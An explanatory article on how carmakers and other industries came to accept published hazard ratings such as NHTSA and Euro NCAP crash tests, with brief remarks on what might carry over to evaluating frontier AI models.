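# How other industries were brought to accept standardized hazard ratings, and what would transfer to AI models

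## What is a hazard rating, and why do the firms being rated resist one?

A hazard rating is a published score or grade of how dangerous a product is. The tester applies the same method to every maker's product so that buyers, insurers or regulators can compare them. The most familiar examples are the stars that a New Car Assessment Programme (NCAP) gives new cars after crash-testing them, with results published by make and model. Restaurant hygiene grades work similarly.

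Few industries have welcomed such comparisons. Carmakers, drug companies and engine makers all resisted outside testing or compulsory publication, and all are now subject to some form of it. Companies that build advanced AI models now face similar demands, and the people making them often cite cars as the example. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that nobody would rely on a carmaker's own word about crash safety, yet claims about the safety of AI systems rest on tests that developers run themselves or give to vendors they choose.

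### Ratings, standards, disclosure rules and registries

A minimum standard is a legal requirement that a product must meet before anyone may sell it. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the economic research on published quality information, note that such a standard does not distinguish among the products that meet it. A rating does, but it does not directly keep a bad product off the market. A one-star car is still legal to sell. If the rating works, it works because people stop buying that car or its maker fears they will.

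A disclosure rule requires companies or public bodies to publish certain facts, but not necessarily a rating. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) gives two contrasting American examples. In 1993 a microbe in Milwaukee's water supply made about 400,000 people ill, and three years later Congress ordered water authorities to report contaminants to their customers. The reports used technical terms, were as much as a year out of date and did not let customers compare one town with another. Since 1998, Los Angeles County has required restaurants to post a letter grade from A to C in the window. Early research found that restaurants with high grades gained revenue, those with a C lost it, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. However, reducing an inspection to a grade sacrifices accuracy for simplicity, and whoever does it also decides for diners which faults matter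 most.

A registry is more modest. It is a public list of what exists, with no verdict on any entry. In medicine, trial registration means recording a study's existence, design and planned outcomes in a public database before the study begins. One aim of a registry, according to a summary of a 2005 workshop at the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, is to link every trial that starts to a reported outcome. People can then see which trials have not reported one. This makes it harder for a company to engage in selective publication, which means publishing the favourable results and withholding the rest.

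Ratings can lead to minimum standards, and standards can make part of a rating unnecessary. After rollover crashes involving defective Firestone tires and top-heavy SUVs killed 271 people, Congress in 2000 ordered rollover ratings for new vehicles. Five stars meant a chance of 10 percent or less of rolling over in a single-vehicle crash, and one star meant a chance of 40 percent or more. Fung and colleagues count thirty models with only one or two stars in 2001 and one in 2005. It is hard to say how much of that drop the ratings caused, since the scandal had also given buyers and manufacturers reasons to worry about rollovers. In 2005 Congress told regulators to write a minimum standard as well. In Europe, electronic stability control no longer helps buyers choose between new cars, because the law has required it on all of them since 2014. The Dutch road safety institute SWOV explains that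 Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, no longer tests for it because of that requirement.

### Three cases and three properties

Most of the evidence on how industries came to accept this kind of scrutiny comes from three cases. In crash testing, governments and consumer groups published results for named models despite the makers' protests. In medicine, journal editors and later legislators pressed drug companies to register their trials. In emissions testing, regulators changed their methods after the discovery in 2015 that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with a defeat device, a part or program that detects when a product is being tested and changes how it behaves. Those cars had passed type approval, an official certification that allows a company to sell a model based on tests of sample vehicles.

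Only the crash tests are ratings in the strict sense. Trial registration makes the published record complete but does not rank one drug above another, and the emissions reforms are meant to make laboratory results hold on the road. Both belong alongside crash tests because a trustworthy ranking needs what they supply. It has to be *comparable*, with one method for every maker, and *complete*, so that nobody can run five tests and publish only the best. It also has to be *true to use*, meaning that the product behaves for its owner as it did in the test, so a ranking of engines is worth very little if the engines can detect the test bench.

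### The objections that keep coming back

Industries have spent substantial sums to avoid disclosure, and their arguments are similar. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) lists three American campaigns. Used-car dealers' lobbying ended federal inspection and disclosure rules in 1976, restaurants opposed the Los Angeles grade cards in 1998, and hospitals fought a proposal in 2000 to make them report fatal and other serious medical errors.

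One objection is that the test is unrealistic. The AA's *20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017) recalls that when Euro NCAP published its first results in February 1997, the industry replied that carmakers would have to build cars like battering rams to pass. A fair version of this complaint is that any test covers only a few conditions out of many. A comment in The Independent's *NCAP stars lose their sparkle* conceded only that the stars show which vehicle would protect best "in a specific accident".

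Carmakers also said that no car could earn four stars, then the maximum rating. Volvo's S40 earned four stars five months later, according to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*. This objection is the easiest to settle because a single good result disproves it.

*The public will misread the result.* The restaurant trade argued that grades reduce complex matters to a letter that depends on one inspector's judgement. People do misread ratings, and makers' advertising sometimes contributes. The Independent reported that Renault advertised its small Modus as a five-star car, but the version Euro NCAP crash-tested had curtain airbags that the entry-level model lacked.

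*The results are trade secrets.* Drug companies worried that a clinical trial registry would show competitors what they were working on. At the Institute of Medicine workshop, the dispute had narrowed to a handful of fields, including a trial's hypothesis and its primary and secondary outcome measures. Participants discussed having companies submit these fields at the start of a trial and releasing them later. Delayed release answers much of the objection, but outsiders need those same fields to see whether a company has changed its measure of success midway.

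*Publishing risk results can expose a firm to lawsuits.* *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a survey of what AI companies make public, found that only 4 of 13 companies tested their models for risks before release and reported the results on release. It suggests this is because a capability score helps sell the model, while a risk score could increase the developer's liability to customers who are harmed.

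Firms object that testing costs too much, in staff time and delay as well as fees. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. They expect developers to worry about these costs, as well as intellectual property and legal exposure, but think contract templates, vetting of evaluators and agreed rules on redaction can manage most of these concerns. Their proposal is for inspection rather than ratings, but a drug company in 2005 would have recognized the same concerns.

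### Who gains and who loses

Some firm has to come last in a ranking, and Dranove and Jin describe the basic conflict as one between buyers who want information and makers of poor products who want to hide among the good ones. Well-known makers of weak products have the most to lose, while good makers without a famous name have the most to gain. For example, Dranove and Jin write that, according to conventional wisdom, strong reviews in the magazine *Consumer Reports* were critical to the Japanese carmakers' success in America in the 1970s.

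Makers of good products can also have reasons not to disclose their quality. In Hotz and Xiao's model, two firms differ both in quality and in some matter of taste, such as location. Once buyers know the quality of both, they may find it easier to switch between them, and the resulting price competition can reduce even the better firm's profits. A firm that scores well this year may also fear having to publish a lower score next year. And some information hurts every firm in an industry. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette manufacturers, none of which wants to publicise long-term harm, even if its own cigarettes do less of it.

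Each member of the public gains only a little from a hazard rating, and few people organise to support one. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2003) observes that companies may see disclosure as a threat to their reputation and markets, while the consumers, employees and residents who benefit seldom form a lobby that could sustain a scheme. A proposed rating therefore tends to face determined opposition from the start, with only weak support.

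### Why silence should not pay, and why it often does

In some economic models, sellers disclose quality voluntarily because buyers assume the worst about whatever is left unsaid, so anyone who wants to make disclosure compulsory has to explain why compulsion is necessary. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxed apples who may keep quiet about the number in the box but may not lie. If the label promises "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If there is no label, the buyer assumes the box is empty. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for any salesman facing a buyer who can detect that he is withholding information. The buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response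 is to reveal everything.

The result holds even if buyers start out less suspicious. In a simple example, five firms sell products of quality 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each firm knows its own number and can publish it truthfully at no cost, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If a firm stays silent, buyers assume its quality is the average among the firms still silent.

| Firms still silent | Price a silent firm gets | Firms that gain by publishing |
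|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

Each firm that discloses lowers the average quality of those still silent, until only the worst firm is silent and buyers can identify it. Economists call this unraveling. It happens because buyers are suspicious of silence, and it doesn't require competition, since Grossman's seller is a monopolist. If the argument held in practice, a law forcing firms to publish would be unnecessary.

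Voluntary disclosure fails in practice because it requires a lot of both firms and buyers. Suppose five firms sell products worth 1 to 5, and buyers don't notice which firms have published their quality, so they keep assuming that any silent firm's product is worth 3. Firms 4 and 5 still publish, but firms 1 and 2 stay silent and charge a price of 3 for products worth less. Dranove and Jin think something like this happens with hospitals, because patients tend to believe their own hospital is above average whether or not it publishes anything.

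The cost of testing and publishing stops the process partway. If it is 1.25, firm 5 nets 3.75 and firm 4 nets 2.75 by publishing, and both do better than they would by staying silent. Firm 3 would net only 1.75, less than the 2 it gets by staying silent along with firms 1 and 2. So only the firms with the best products publish scores, and buyers get none for the products they most need to know about.

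A firm may also not know its own score, so buyers cannot tell whether a silent firm is hiding a bad result or never ran the test. Requiring disclosure does not necessarily solve this. A drug company that must publish every finding on side effects might run fewer studies of them, a danger that Dranove and Jin take from earlier theoretical work.

The last difficulty matters most for hazards. Prices in the example follow quality because buyers care about quality, and a buyer may care much less about a danger to someone else. Euro NCAP provides something close to a natural comparison, because the same testers, with the same publicity, scored cars on how well they protected the people inside and how well they protected pedestrians. The European Commission reports that manufacturers, "initially very hostile" to the programme, came to aim for five stars for occupant protection in all their new models.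 It calls their response on pedestrian protection very poor. At the time of its review, fewer than 7 percent of the cars tested had reached three stars for pedestrian protection, and one car had reached four.

### The AI terms

With AI models, too, many of the people at risk are not the customers. A *dangerous capability evaluation* tests how far a model could help someone cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. The result depends heavily on *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through tools, prompts, extra computation or further training. *Frontier developers*, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, usually describe these tests in a *system card*, a report published with the model that also covers its safeguards. Many have also set *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous capability at which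 they say they will add safeguards. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that the company spoke of informing governments when a model reached one, but did not commit to publishing its evaluation reports.

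## How did carmakers come to accept published crash-test ratings?

Testers began crashing cars and publishing the results by make and model without carmakers' agreement, in the United States in 1979 and in Europe in 1997. Most of the industry objected. Carmakers came to accept the ratings later, when some had good results to advertise and others had bad results to improve.

### A duty to inform buyers

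The American programme is based on the *Motor Vehicle Information and Cost Savings Act* (1972), much of which concerns bumpers and repair bills. Title II gave the Secretary of Transportation a year to study how to measure a car's resistance to damage, how easy it is to repair, and its "crashworthiness", or how well it protects passengers from injury or death in an accident. The Secretary then had to publish the information in a "simple and readily understandable form" so that buyers could compare makes and models.

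This duty fell on the government. Title II also required insurers to supply, on request, their claims data on damage and injuries for each make and model. It did not require carmakers to publish anything or reach any score. More than six years passed before Title II led to a crash comparison.

Joan Claybrook started the tests as head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, under President Carter. She told the story forty years later in a speech published by NRSPP, an Australian road safety partnership. The minimum standard at the time used a crash into a barrier at 30 mph. In July 1977, after ten years of controversy, the government had issued an airbag rule based on a test at that speed, and Claybrook saw no political chance of raising the speed soon. Two of her staff, the engineer Jim Hackney and his boss Ken Digges, suggested leaving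 the rule alone, crashing cars at 35 mph and telling the public the results. No car had to pass at 35 mph, so the agency didn't need a new regulation.

Claybrook says a conversation with Pete Estes, the president of General Motors, persuaded her in the spring of 1978. Estes told her that GM tested its cars at only 31 mph to check them against the 30 mph standard. She had assumed manufacturers left a margin of 4 or 5 mph so that small variations on the production line would not push any car below the legal minimum. This is one person's memory of a private conversation, but it illustrates a weakness of any minimum standard, since a company gets no credit for exceeding it.

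NHTSA had no budget for the new tests, so Claybrook used money meant for enforcing the safety standards. The agency first crashed each car at 35 mph, rather than the 30 mph used to judge compliance. A car that stayed within the injury limits at 35 would also have done so at 30, so one crash served both the new tests and enforcement. If a car failed, the agency crashed another of the same model at 30 mph to find out whether it was legal.

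### How the test worked

NHTSA had also tried higher speeds. It crashed three Chevrolet Citations, a new General Motors model that agency staff considered one of the safest on the market, at 35, 40 and 48 mph. At 48 mph the passenger compartment was badly distorted. At 40 mph the fuel system failed and the reading from the driver's head was slightly over the limit. At 35 mph the car passed. The agency settled on 35 mph, which was high enough to expose differences between cars but low enough for at least one ordinary family car to pass.

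GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2005), a review of the programme by Congress's audit agency, describes the crash test. A cable tows the car down a track until the full width of its front hits a rigid barrier. Two dummies the size of an average man, about 5 feet 9 inches and 170 pounds, sit belted in the front seats. Instruments in the dummies measure the forces on different parts of the body.

According to Hollowell and Hackney, in *Evolution of Vehicle Crashworthiness*, NHTSA took its injury measures from the legal standard. The one for the head is the Head Injury Criterion, or HIC, which combines how hard the head decelerates with how long the deceleration lasts:

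HIC = (t₂ − t₁) × (average acceleration of the head between t₁ and t₂)^2.5

Time is in seconds and acceleration is in multiples of gravity (g). Analysts use the start and end times that give the highest value, and the limit is 1,000. An average of 60 g over 36 milliseconds gives about 1,004, which narrowly fails. An average of 80 g over the same time gives about 2,060, so a third more acceleration roughly doubles the score. The chest limit was a deceleration of 60 g, and the load on the upper legs also had a limit.

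The extra 5 mph gives a car 36 percent more kinetic energy than it has at 30 mph, because energy rises with the square of speed. Hollowell and Hackney compared the two tests with real accidents of similar severity. They found that belted people in the front seats died or were injured two to three times as often in crashes like the 35 mph test as in crashes like the 30 mph test.

A crash into a rigid barrier is equivalent to a head-on collision with an identical car, so GAO says that frontal results are comparable only between vehicles of the same class that weigh within 250 pounds of each other. *Using Safety Labels to Make Cars Safer*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that, as a result, if a very small car with five stars collides with a large car with fewer, the people in the small car may fare much worse.

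### The first results

Most cars failed NHTSA's early crash tests. *Car safety circa 1979* (2017), a hobbyist's tally of the agency's data, covers 52 cars from the 1979 and 1980 model years. Only 13 kept both dummies within the head and chest limits, including 12 of the 32 American cars and one of the 20 imports. The average Head Injury Criterion (HIC) score was 1,288 for the driver and 1,332 for the passenger. Failing was not illegal, because the legally required test was still run at a lower speed, 30 mph.

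The gap between American and imported cars in the crash tests mattered commercially. Small Japanese cars were selling fast in America because they used little fuel. In her NRSPP speech, Claybrook recalls inviting the Japanese manufacturers to lunch at a 1978 conference in Paris and warning them that their cars had done badly at 35 mph and that she would publish the results by make and model. After a silence, they asked when. By her account, the first press conference was in early spring 1979, and the Japanese companies came with statements about how they were improving their cars. Other records put the first release in October.

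Some of the failures surprised the carmakers themselves. Volvo and Mercedes had long advertised safety, yet a 1979 Volvo and a 1980 Mercedes both recorded high HIC values for driver and passenger. Hollowell and Hackney trace this to safety belts that were too long and let out so much slack that the dummies' heads struck the steering wheel and instrument panel. No one has shown that either company knew of the fault before the tests, which were run at a speed the law did not require. The fault was fairly easy to fix, and both companies changed the design.

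Hollowell and Hackney list many models that improved after a poor first result. The figures below are HIC values, which have a limit of 1,000.

| Model | First result: driver / passenger | Later result: driver / passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Civic | 2,030 / 2,093 (1979) | 607 / 492 (1981) |
| Volvo DL | 1,782 / 1,889 (1979) | 550 / 381 (1982) |
| Toyota Celica | 849 / 1,862 (1979) | 702 / 530 (1982) |
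| Ford Tempo | 2,955 / 1,104 (1984) | 721 / 470 (1988) |
| Ford Taurus | 1,209 / 695 (1986) | 707 / 359 (1988) |

Both authors worked for NHTSA, and Hackney had helped to invent the programme, so these are its success stories rather than a random sample. They do show that manufacturers were paying attention. The Civic's driver reading was even worse in the 1980 model, at 2,626, before the 1981 model passed easily.

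NHTSA did not publish everything it learned. The first thirteen cars carried a third dummy, representing a six-year-old child in the back seat with only a lap belt. Its head injury criterion (HIC) exceeded the limit in all twelve cars with usable readings, and averaged 2,711. The dummy's upper body had folded over the belt until its head hit the seat in front, the floor or another part of the car. Nobody seems to have released those results at the time, and nearly 25 years passed before the programme put another dummy in the back for a frontal test.

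### *The Car Book* and the industry's reply

People were sending NHTSA about 200,000 letters a year asking about car safety, but its engineers' reports were too technical to be much use to them. Claybrook gave the job of explaining the results to Jack Gillis, a young employee in the fuel economy office who had a marketing degree.

In the summer of 1980 Gillis visited a vice president at Ford, who told him that safety did not sell. Executives at other companies had said the same. Ford had advertised safety years earlier and concluded that people said they cared about it but ignored it in the showroom. Gillis ran focus groups and found a different explanation. People assumed that the government kept unsafe cars off the market and that all cars were about equally safe. Both beliefs were wrong, but people who held them had no reason to ask a dealer about crash protection.

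*The Car Book*, a free 68-page booklet, appeared before Carter left office in January 1981. It listed crash results by make and model, with a pass or a fail for each car. Claybrook offered it to viewers of Phil Donahue's national television show, and 450,000 people asked for a copy. These requests are good evidence that people wanted the information, but they don't show that anyone bought a different car.

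The results kept coming out at awkward times for the manufacturers. In January 1981 The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (2)* reported that Chrysler's K-cars and Ford's Escort and Lynx had failed crash tests at 35 mph. Chrysler was counting on the K-cars for its survival, and Ford was counting on its new subcompacts to hold off imports.

Leaders of the American car industry went to see the Secretary of Transportation to complain about the book, and he summoned Claybrook. She told him that NHTSA had always made its crash data public and that the book only made the data easier to understand. When he objected that she should have warned him, she replied that his office had approved the press release, and he let the matter drop.

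The industry publicly called the programme inaccurate, ineffective and misleading, according to Gillis in the Consumer Federation of America's *Celebrating the 40th Anniversary of NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program* (2019). He finds it ironic that American companies were the loudest critics and spent millions of dollars fighting a programme in which their cars did best, at a time when Japanese competition was hurting them badly. They could have advertised the results. Gillis guesses that the Japanese companies spent less on improving their cars than the American companies spent on trying to stop the tests.

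The American companies won a partial victory when Ronald Reagan became president. Raymond Peck, his choice to run NHTSA, ended *The Car Book* even though Gillis had proposed charging two dollars a copy so that it would cost the government nothing, according to *The US Invented Life-Saving Car Safety Ratings. Now They're Useless*. The Consumer Federation of America's *New Government Auto Safety Ratings Will Bring About Safer Vehicles* (2015) attributes the decision to the carmakers' lobbying. Gillis left the government and published the next edition with the Center for Auto Safety, a non-profit group, and new editions were still appearing almost forty years later.

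The tests themselves continued. Claybrook thinks that Peck was afraid to stop something so popular. Congress had also made developing crashworthiness information a legal duty, which an administrator could neglect or carry out quietly but could not repeal. The U.S. Code's *Passenger motor vehicle information* still says that the Secretary "shall maintain a program" for developing this information.

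### From test scores to window stickers

In 1986 NHTSA began to let manufacturers pay for an extra test if they had improved a model or added a new safety feature. The agency kept control of the procedure and the test site. Ford had the Taurus retested after changing its design. Audi asked for a test of its Audi 100, which had a driver's airbag and belts that tightened in a crash. The driver's HIC was 185, the lowest the programme had recorded, and Audi used the result extensively in its advertising. An earlier model, the Audi 5000, had scored 2,105 for the driver in 1985. Hollowell and Hackney suggest that Audi may have changed its attitude to the programme.

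Other manufacturers followed, although Claybrook notes that they usually mentioned the tests only when the results were flattering. According to the 2015 Consumer Federation article, the companies eventually realised that safety did sell cars, contrary to what the Ford executive had told Gillis in 1980.

For its first fourteen years the programme gave the public raw injury numbers. Few car buyers know what a HIC of 1,200 means, and in 1991 and 1992 congressional committees asked NHTSA to find a better way to communicate the results. The agency introduced star ratings in 1993, according to NHTSA's *How Vehicle Safety Has Improved Over the Decades*. It used data on human injuries to convert each dummy's head and chest readings into a single probability of serious injury, which GAO describes as one that needs immediate hospital treatment or threatens life. In the frontal test, five stars meant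 a probability of 10 percent or less, and one star meant 46 percent or more. A car that only just met the old limits, with a HIC of 1,000 and a chest reading of 60 g, had a probability of about 34 percent and earned three stars. Carmakers therefore had a reason to improve cars that already passed.

NHTSA also added ratings for side impacts, starting with the 1997 model year, and for rollover, starting with 2001. By 2004 it was running 85 crash tests and 36 rollover tests a year on a budget of $7.7 million. It picked models it expected to sell well, or that had a new structure or better safety equipment. GAO says NHTSA bought the cars for its crash tests from dealers around the country and chose the basic version with standard equipment. This made it hard for a manufacturer to supply a specially prepared car, or to earn stars with an option that most buyers would not pay for. About 85 percent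 of new vehicles sold had a crash rating, since NHTSA carried results over from year to year if a model had not changed much.

Buyers still had to look up the ratings, since dealers rarely volunteered them. A committee of the National Research Council had recommended putting a safety label on the car itself. Congress did something similar in the Stars on Cars Act of 2005, which required the window price sticker on every new car to show the government's ratings. The act came 33 years after Congress first called for simple comparisons. Claybrook credits consumer groups, who asked for the provision, and Senator Mike DeWine, who added it to a larger bill.

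The label was little help to buyers when a car had no rating. In *Testimony of Joan Claybrook on suggestions for enhancements*, Claybrook (2007) complained that ratings often appeared many months after a model went on sale, and that NHTSA never tested many models. She proposed that manufacturers run the tests before launch and that NHTSA repeat some at random to check them. That would have filled the gaps, but buyers would then have depended on the makers' own tests for most results.

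### Euro NCAP and the seven superminis

Europe had no such programme until the late 1990s, and its legal test was weaker than the American one. According to the AA, a British motoring organisation, the law before Euro NCAP required only a frontal crash at 30 mph without dummies. A car passed or failed depending on how far the steering wheel moved, and nobody published the results. The European Union had been trying to introduce better frontal and side tests, but the car industry had lobbied hard to weaken them. The version that became law applied to newly launched models from 1998 and to all new cars only from October 2003.

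Global NCAP lists Euro NCAP's backers as the British and Swedish governments, the FIA (the international federation of motoring organisations) and an international group of consumer testing bodies. The AA, a founding member, also lists the Dutch government. Euro NCAP had no legal power to make a company submit a car, change a design or take a model off the market, but it could buy cars already in showrooms, crash them and publish the results.

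In Euro NCAP's frontal test, a car travelling at 64 km/h (40 mph) hits a block of crushable metal with 40 percent of its width, on the driver's side. This imitates a common kind of head-on collision, in which two cars overlap only partly. One side of the structure has to absorb most of the energy, so the test shows whether the passenger compartment keeps its shape. The American test, a crash into a full-width wall, stops the car more abruptly and is a harder test of belts and airbags. The new European law used a similar offset test at 56 km/h, so Euro NCAP's version involved about 30 percent more energy. The AA says a car that only just met the law would have earned roughly one star.

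Euro NCAP chose seven popular small hatchbacks, or "superminis", for its first round of tests and published the results on 4 February 1997. The maximum rating was four stars.

| Stars for protecting adults inside | Cars |
|---|---|
| 3 | Ford Fiesta, Volkswagen Polo |
| 2 | Fiat Punto, Nissan Micra, Opel/Vauxhall Corsa, Renault Clio |
| 1 | Rover 100 |

All seven cars were legal. Rover had advertised the 100's "improved safety features", which included bars in the doors and an optional airbag for the driver. The frontal test half crushed the car. The AA's president, Edmund King, said seeing it made him shake and feel sick, and he remembers police officers refusing to drive that model after learning the result. Photographs of the wreck probably had more effect than its one-star rating, because people who knew nothing about injury criteria could see how little room was left for the driver.

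Rover could have kept selling the 100 unchanged until 2003, but it withdrew the car within six months. The AA calls this a direct result of the test, though it helped to found the testing programme and is not a neutral source. The 100 was also an old design, developed from the 1980 Austin Metro, and Rover would have had to replace it before long. Still, the timing makes it hard to believe that the rating had no effect.

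### The end of "impossible"

In July 1997, Volvo's S40 earned four stars, which the industry had claimed no car could do. The European Commission describes a steady stream of four-star cars from then on. Euro NCAP later added a fifth star, and in June 2001 the Renault Laguna became the first car to earn it. Some people then said that five stars were too much to ask of a supermini, until the Renault Modus earned them in November 2004.

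When every manufacturer scored badly, all of them had a reason to attack the test. Once Volvo earned four stars, it benefited from public trust in the test, and any rival that still called the test absurd had to explain how Volvo had passed it. The AA dates the change in the industry's attitude to Volvo's four-star result.

American experience suggests that a high score divides an industry only if the company that earns it wants to advertise it. General Motors had a car that passed at 35 mph from the beginning, and American cars generally did better than imports, yet the American companies attacked the programme for years. They don't seem to have believed that buyers cared. Volvo, by contrast, already sold its cars on safety, and so did Audi by the time it advertised the Audi 100's result.

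By Euro NCAP's tenth anniversary the head of Fiat, whose Punto had earned two stars in the first round, was congratulating the organisation on behalf of Europe's carmakers, who he said were "proud to be associated with this initiative". By 2017 nine out of ten new cars sold in Europe had a rating, and manufacturers were helping to develop new tests. Michiel van Ratingen, Euro NCAP's secretary general, thinks their help is necessary, because outsiders can hardly design a test for new technology such as automatic braking without knowing in detail how it works. Manufacturers and their suppliers can advise on a test, but they cannot be members of Euro NCAP, and the members decide what the test will be.

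One danger of this cooperation is that companies that help write a test also learn early how to do well in it. Evidence is mixed on whether better scores meant fewer deaths or mainly better preparation for the test.

### Who pays for the tests

Crash testing is expensive compared with other consumer advice, but cheap for the car industry. In its first twenty years Euro NCAP spent more than €160 million on testing, crashed about 1,800 cars and published over 630 ratings. It spent roughly €90,000 per car crashed, not counting the price of the car. Governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups support Euro NCAP as members, and manufacturers can sponsor tests of their own models. In the United States, taxpayers fund the regular tests and manufacturers pay for the optional ones.

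A third source of money is American car insurers, who fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit organisation that runs crash tests and publishes its own ratings. Insurers pay for repairs and injuries, so they save money if cars protect people better or cost less to mend. They were interested in testing before NHTSA published ratings. In the early 1970s the IIHS drove cars into a barrier at 5 mph and estimated the repair bills, which averaged $332 for four full-size sedans and $150 for small cars.

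The insurers' interests do not depend on any carmaker's sales, though they are not identical to the public's, because a car that is cheap to repair is not necessarily safe. The IIHS can also move faster than a government agency, since it can introduce a harder test when its staff think cars need one. According to GAO, NHTSA's practice is to change the legal standards before it considers changing its ratings, and it usually asks for public comments first.

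In one test by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), only the left quarter of a car's front hits a rigid wall at 40 mph. Federal standards required only a full-width frontal crash at a lower speed. Gardner Business Media's *Small Cars Struggle with IIHS's New Crash Test* reports that just one of a dozen small models, the Honda Civic, earned the top score in one round. Manufacturers that had designed their cars for the government's tests now also had to worry about results from an organisation they did not fund and could not lobby through Congress.

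### What the makers could and could not block

Carmakers were good at delaying rules. The American airbag rule took ten years, and industry lobbying in Europe helped keep cars like the Rover 100 legal until 2003. Carmakers also had some success against official publications, such as *The Car Book*. Even the tests could be stopped when only the government ran them. Claybrook recalls that the Nixon White House banned new crash tests in 1969, after NHTSA's first administrator had run some.

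Carmakers could not stop testers from buying their cars, which seems to me the most important difference between the campaigns that the industry won and the ones that it lost. A regulator needs legal authority to set a stricter standard and usually has to go through a long consultation in which companies can object at every stage, whereas a tester needs only a car, a laboratory and enough money to run the crash. Refusing to cooperate gains a manufacturer nothing, because the rating will appear anyway. There were also several independent testers, so putting pressure on any one of them was less useful. After the government dropped *The Car Book*, a non-profit group published it, and insurers later paid for tests that the government did not run.

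Besides access, the programmes needed tests that at least one car could pass. NHTSA chose a speed at which the Citation could pass, and Euro NCAP set a top score that Volvo reached within five months. Both tests were hard enough to embarrass most companies, but at least one company could pass each with a car it could sell at an ordinary price. If either programme had started with a test that took ten years of engineering to pass, the manufacturers' complaint that it was unrealistic would have been much harder to answer.

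Public interest also helped, although its effect is harder to isolate. Hundreds of thousands of people asked for *The Car Book*, and Claybrook believes this demand protected the programme under Reagan. But the Japanese manufacturers began to respond before the booklet existed, when they had heard only that NHTSA would publish their results by name. Their American customers could easily choose another small car, and the manufacturers acted without knowing how many would.

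## Did crash-test ratings make cars safer, or only better at the test?

Cars that do well in crash tests protect people better in real crashes, on average. Most American and European studies find this, although estimates of the advantage range from nothing measurable to about 40 percent. It is harder to show that the ratings caused the improvement, and there is good evidence that some makers improved only what the testers measured.

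### Checking the ratings against real crashes

Kahane (1994), in *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions*, a report for NHTSA, explains that a model's death rate is a poor check on its crash-test rating because the death rate also depends on how people drive the car. Among models from 1985 to 1987, the Chevrolet Corvette had 520 deaths a year per million registered cars and the Volvo 740/760 had 60, but a Corvette is not nine times as dangerous to crash in. Adjusting for the size of the car and the age and sex of its drivers helps only a little. The Chevrolet Nova and the four-door Toyota Corolla were essentially the same car, yet after that adjustment the Nova's death rate was 5 percent below expected and the Corolla's was 30 percent below.

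Kahane looked instead at head-on collisions between two cars, where both cars were in the same crash on the same road, however badly one of the drivers had behaved. Federal records contained 396 such collisions in which both drivers wore belts, at least one of them died, and NHTSA had tested both models or close equivalents. Kahane used the cars' weights and the drivers' age and sex to calculate how many drivers would be expected to die, and compared that with how many did.

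In 125 of these collisions, one car had recorded a chest deceleration above 56 g in NHTSA's test and the other had not.

| Chest reading in the test | Expected driver deaths | Actual driver deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 56 g or less | 77.6 | 74 |
| More than 56 g | 68.2 | 80 |

Risk was 19 percent lower in the better cars (1 − (74/80) ÷ (77.6/68.2)). Kahane tried many other ways of separating good cars from poor ones, and most gave a reduction of 15 to 25 percent.

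The test was better at identifying bad cars than at ranking good ones. Kahane found no significant difference in risk between cars with exceptional results and cars with average results. The load on the dummy's thighs also predicted deaths about as well as the head and chest readings, although leg injuries alone seldom kill. Kahane suggests this is partly because well-designed cars tend to have low readings everywhere. If so, the leg reading was partly a sign of careful engineering, and a maker could have improved it without reducing the risk of death.

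### Swedish, German and British evidence

In *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, Lie and Tingvall (2002) used a similar method on Swedish police reports of two-car crashes. For each star level, they divided the number of severely or fatally injured drivers in the rated cars by the number in the opposing cars. A ratio below 1 means that the rated cars did better than the opposing cars. For three-star cars, the numbers were 127 and 208, a ratio of 0.61.

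| Euro NCAP rating | Crashes with a severe or fatal injury | Injury ratio | Ratio with the effect of weight removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,227 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Two stars | 226 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Three stars | 267 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Four stars | 59 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Lie and Tingvall conclude that cars with three or four stars were about 30 percent safer than two-star or unrated cars. Some of that advantage came from weight, since the three-star cars averaged 1,450 kg and the two-star cars 1,260 kg. In the last column, three-star cars are 16 percent better than two-star cars, and four-star cars 21 percent better. Ratings made no difference to the risk of minor injuries, which include neck injuries that can cause pain for years.

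Later Swedish research covers more than 100,000 crashes and includes five-star cars. In *Developments in car crash safety and comparisons between results from Euro NCAP*, Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues found that drivers of five-star cars had a 22 percent lower risk of serious or fatal injury than drivers of two-star cars, and a 40 percent lower risk of death, plus or minus 16 percentage points.

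Pastor's *Paired-Comparison Study* started with 495 frontal collisions between rated cars in Germany in which someone was killed or seriously injured. When a four-star car collided with a one-star car of the same weight and one driver fared better than the other, it was the driver of the four-star car about 70 percent of the time. But weight mattered even more than stars. Pastor estimated that in a collision between a 2,000 kg one-star car and a 1,500 kg four-star car, each driver would have an equal chance of faring better.

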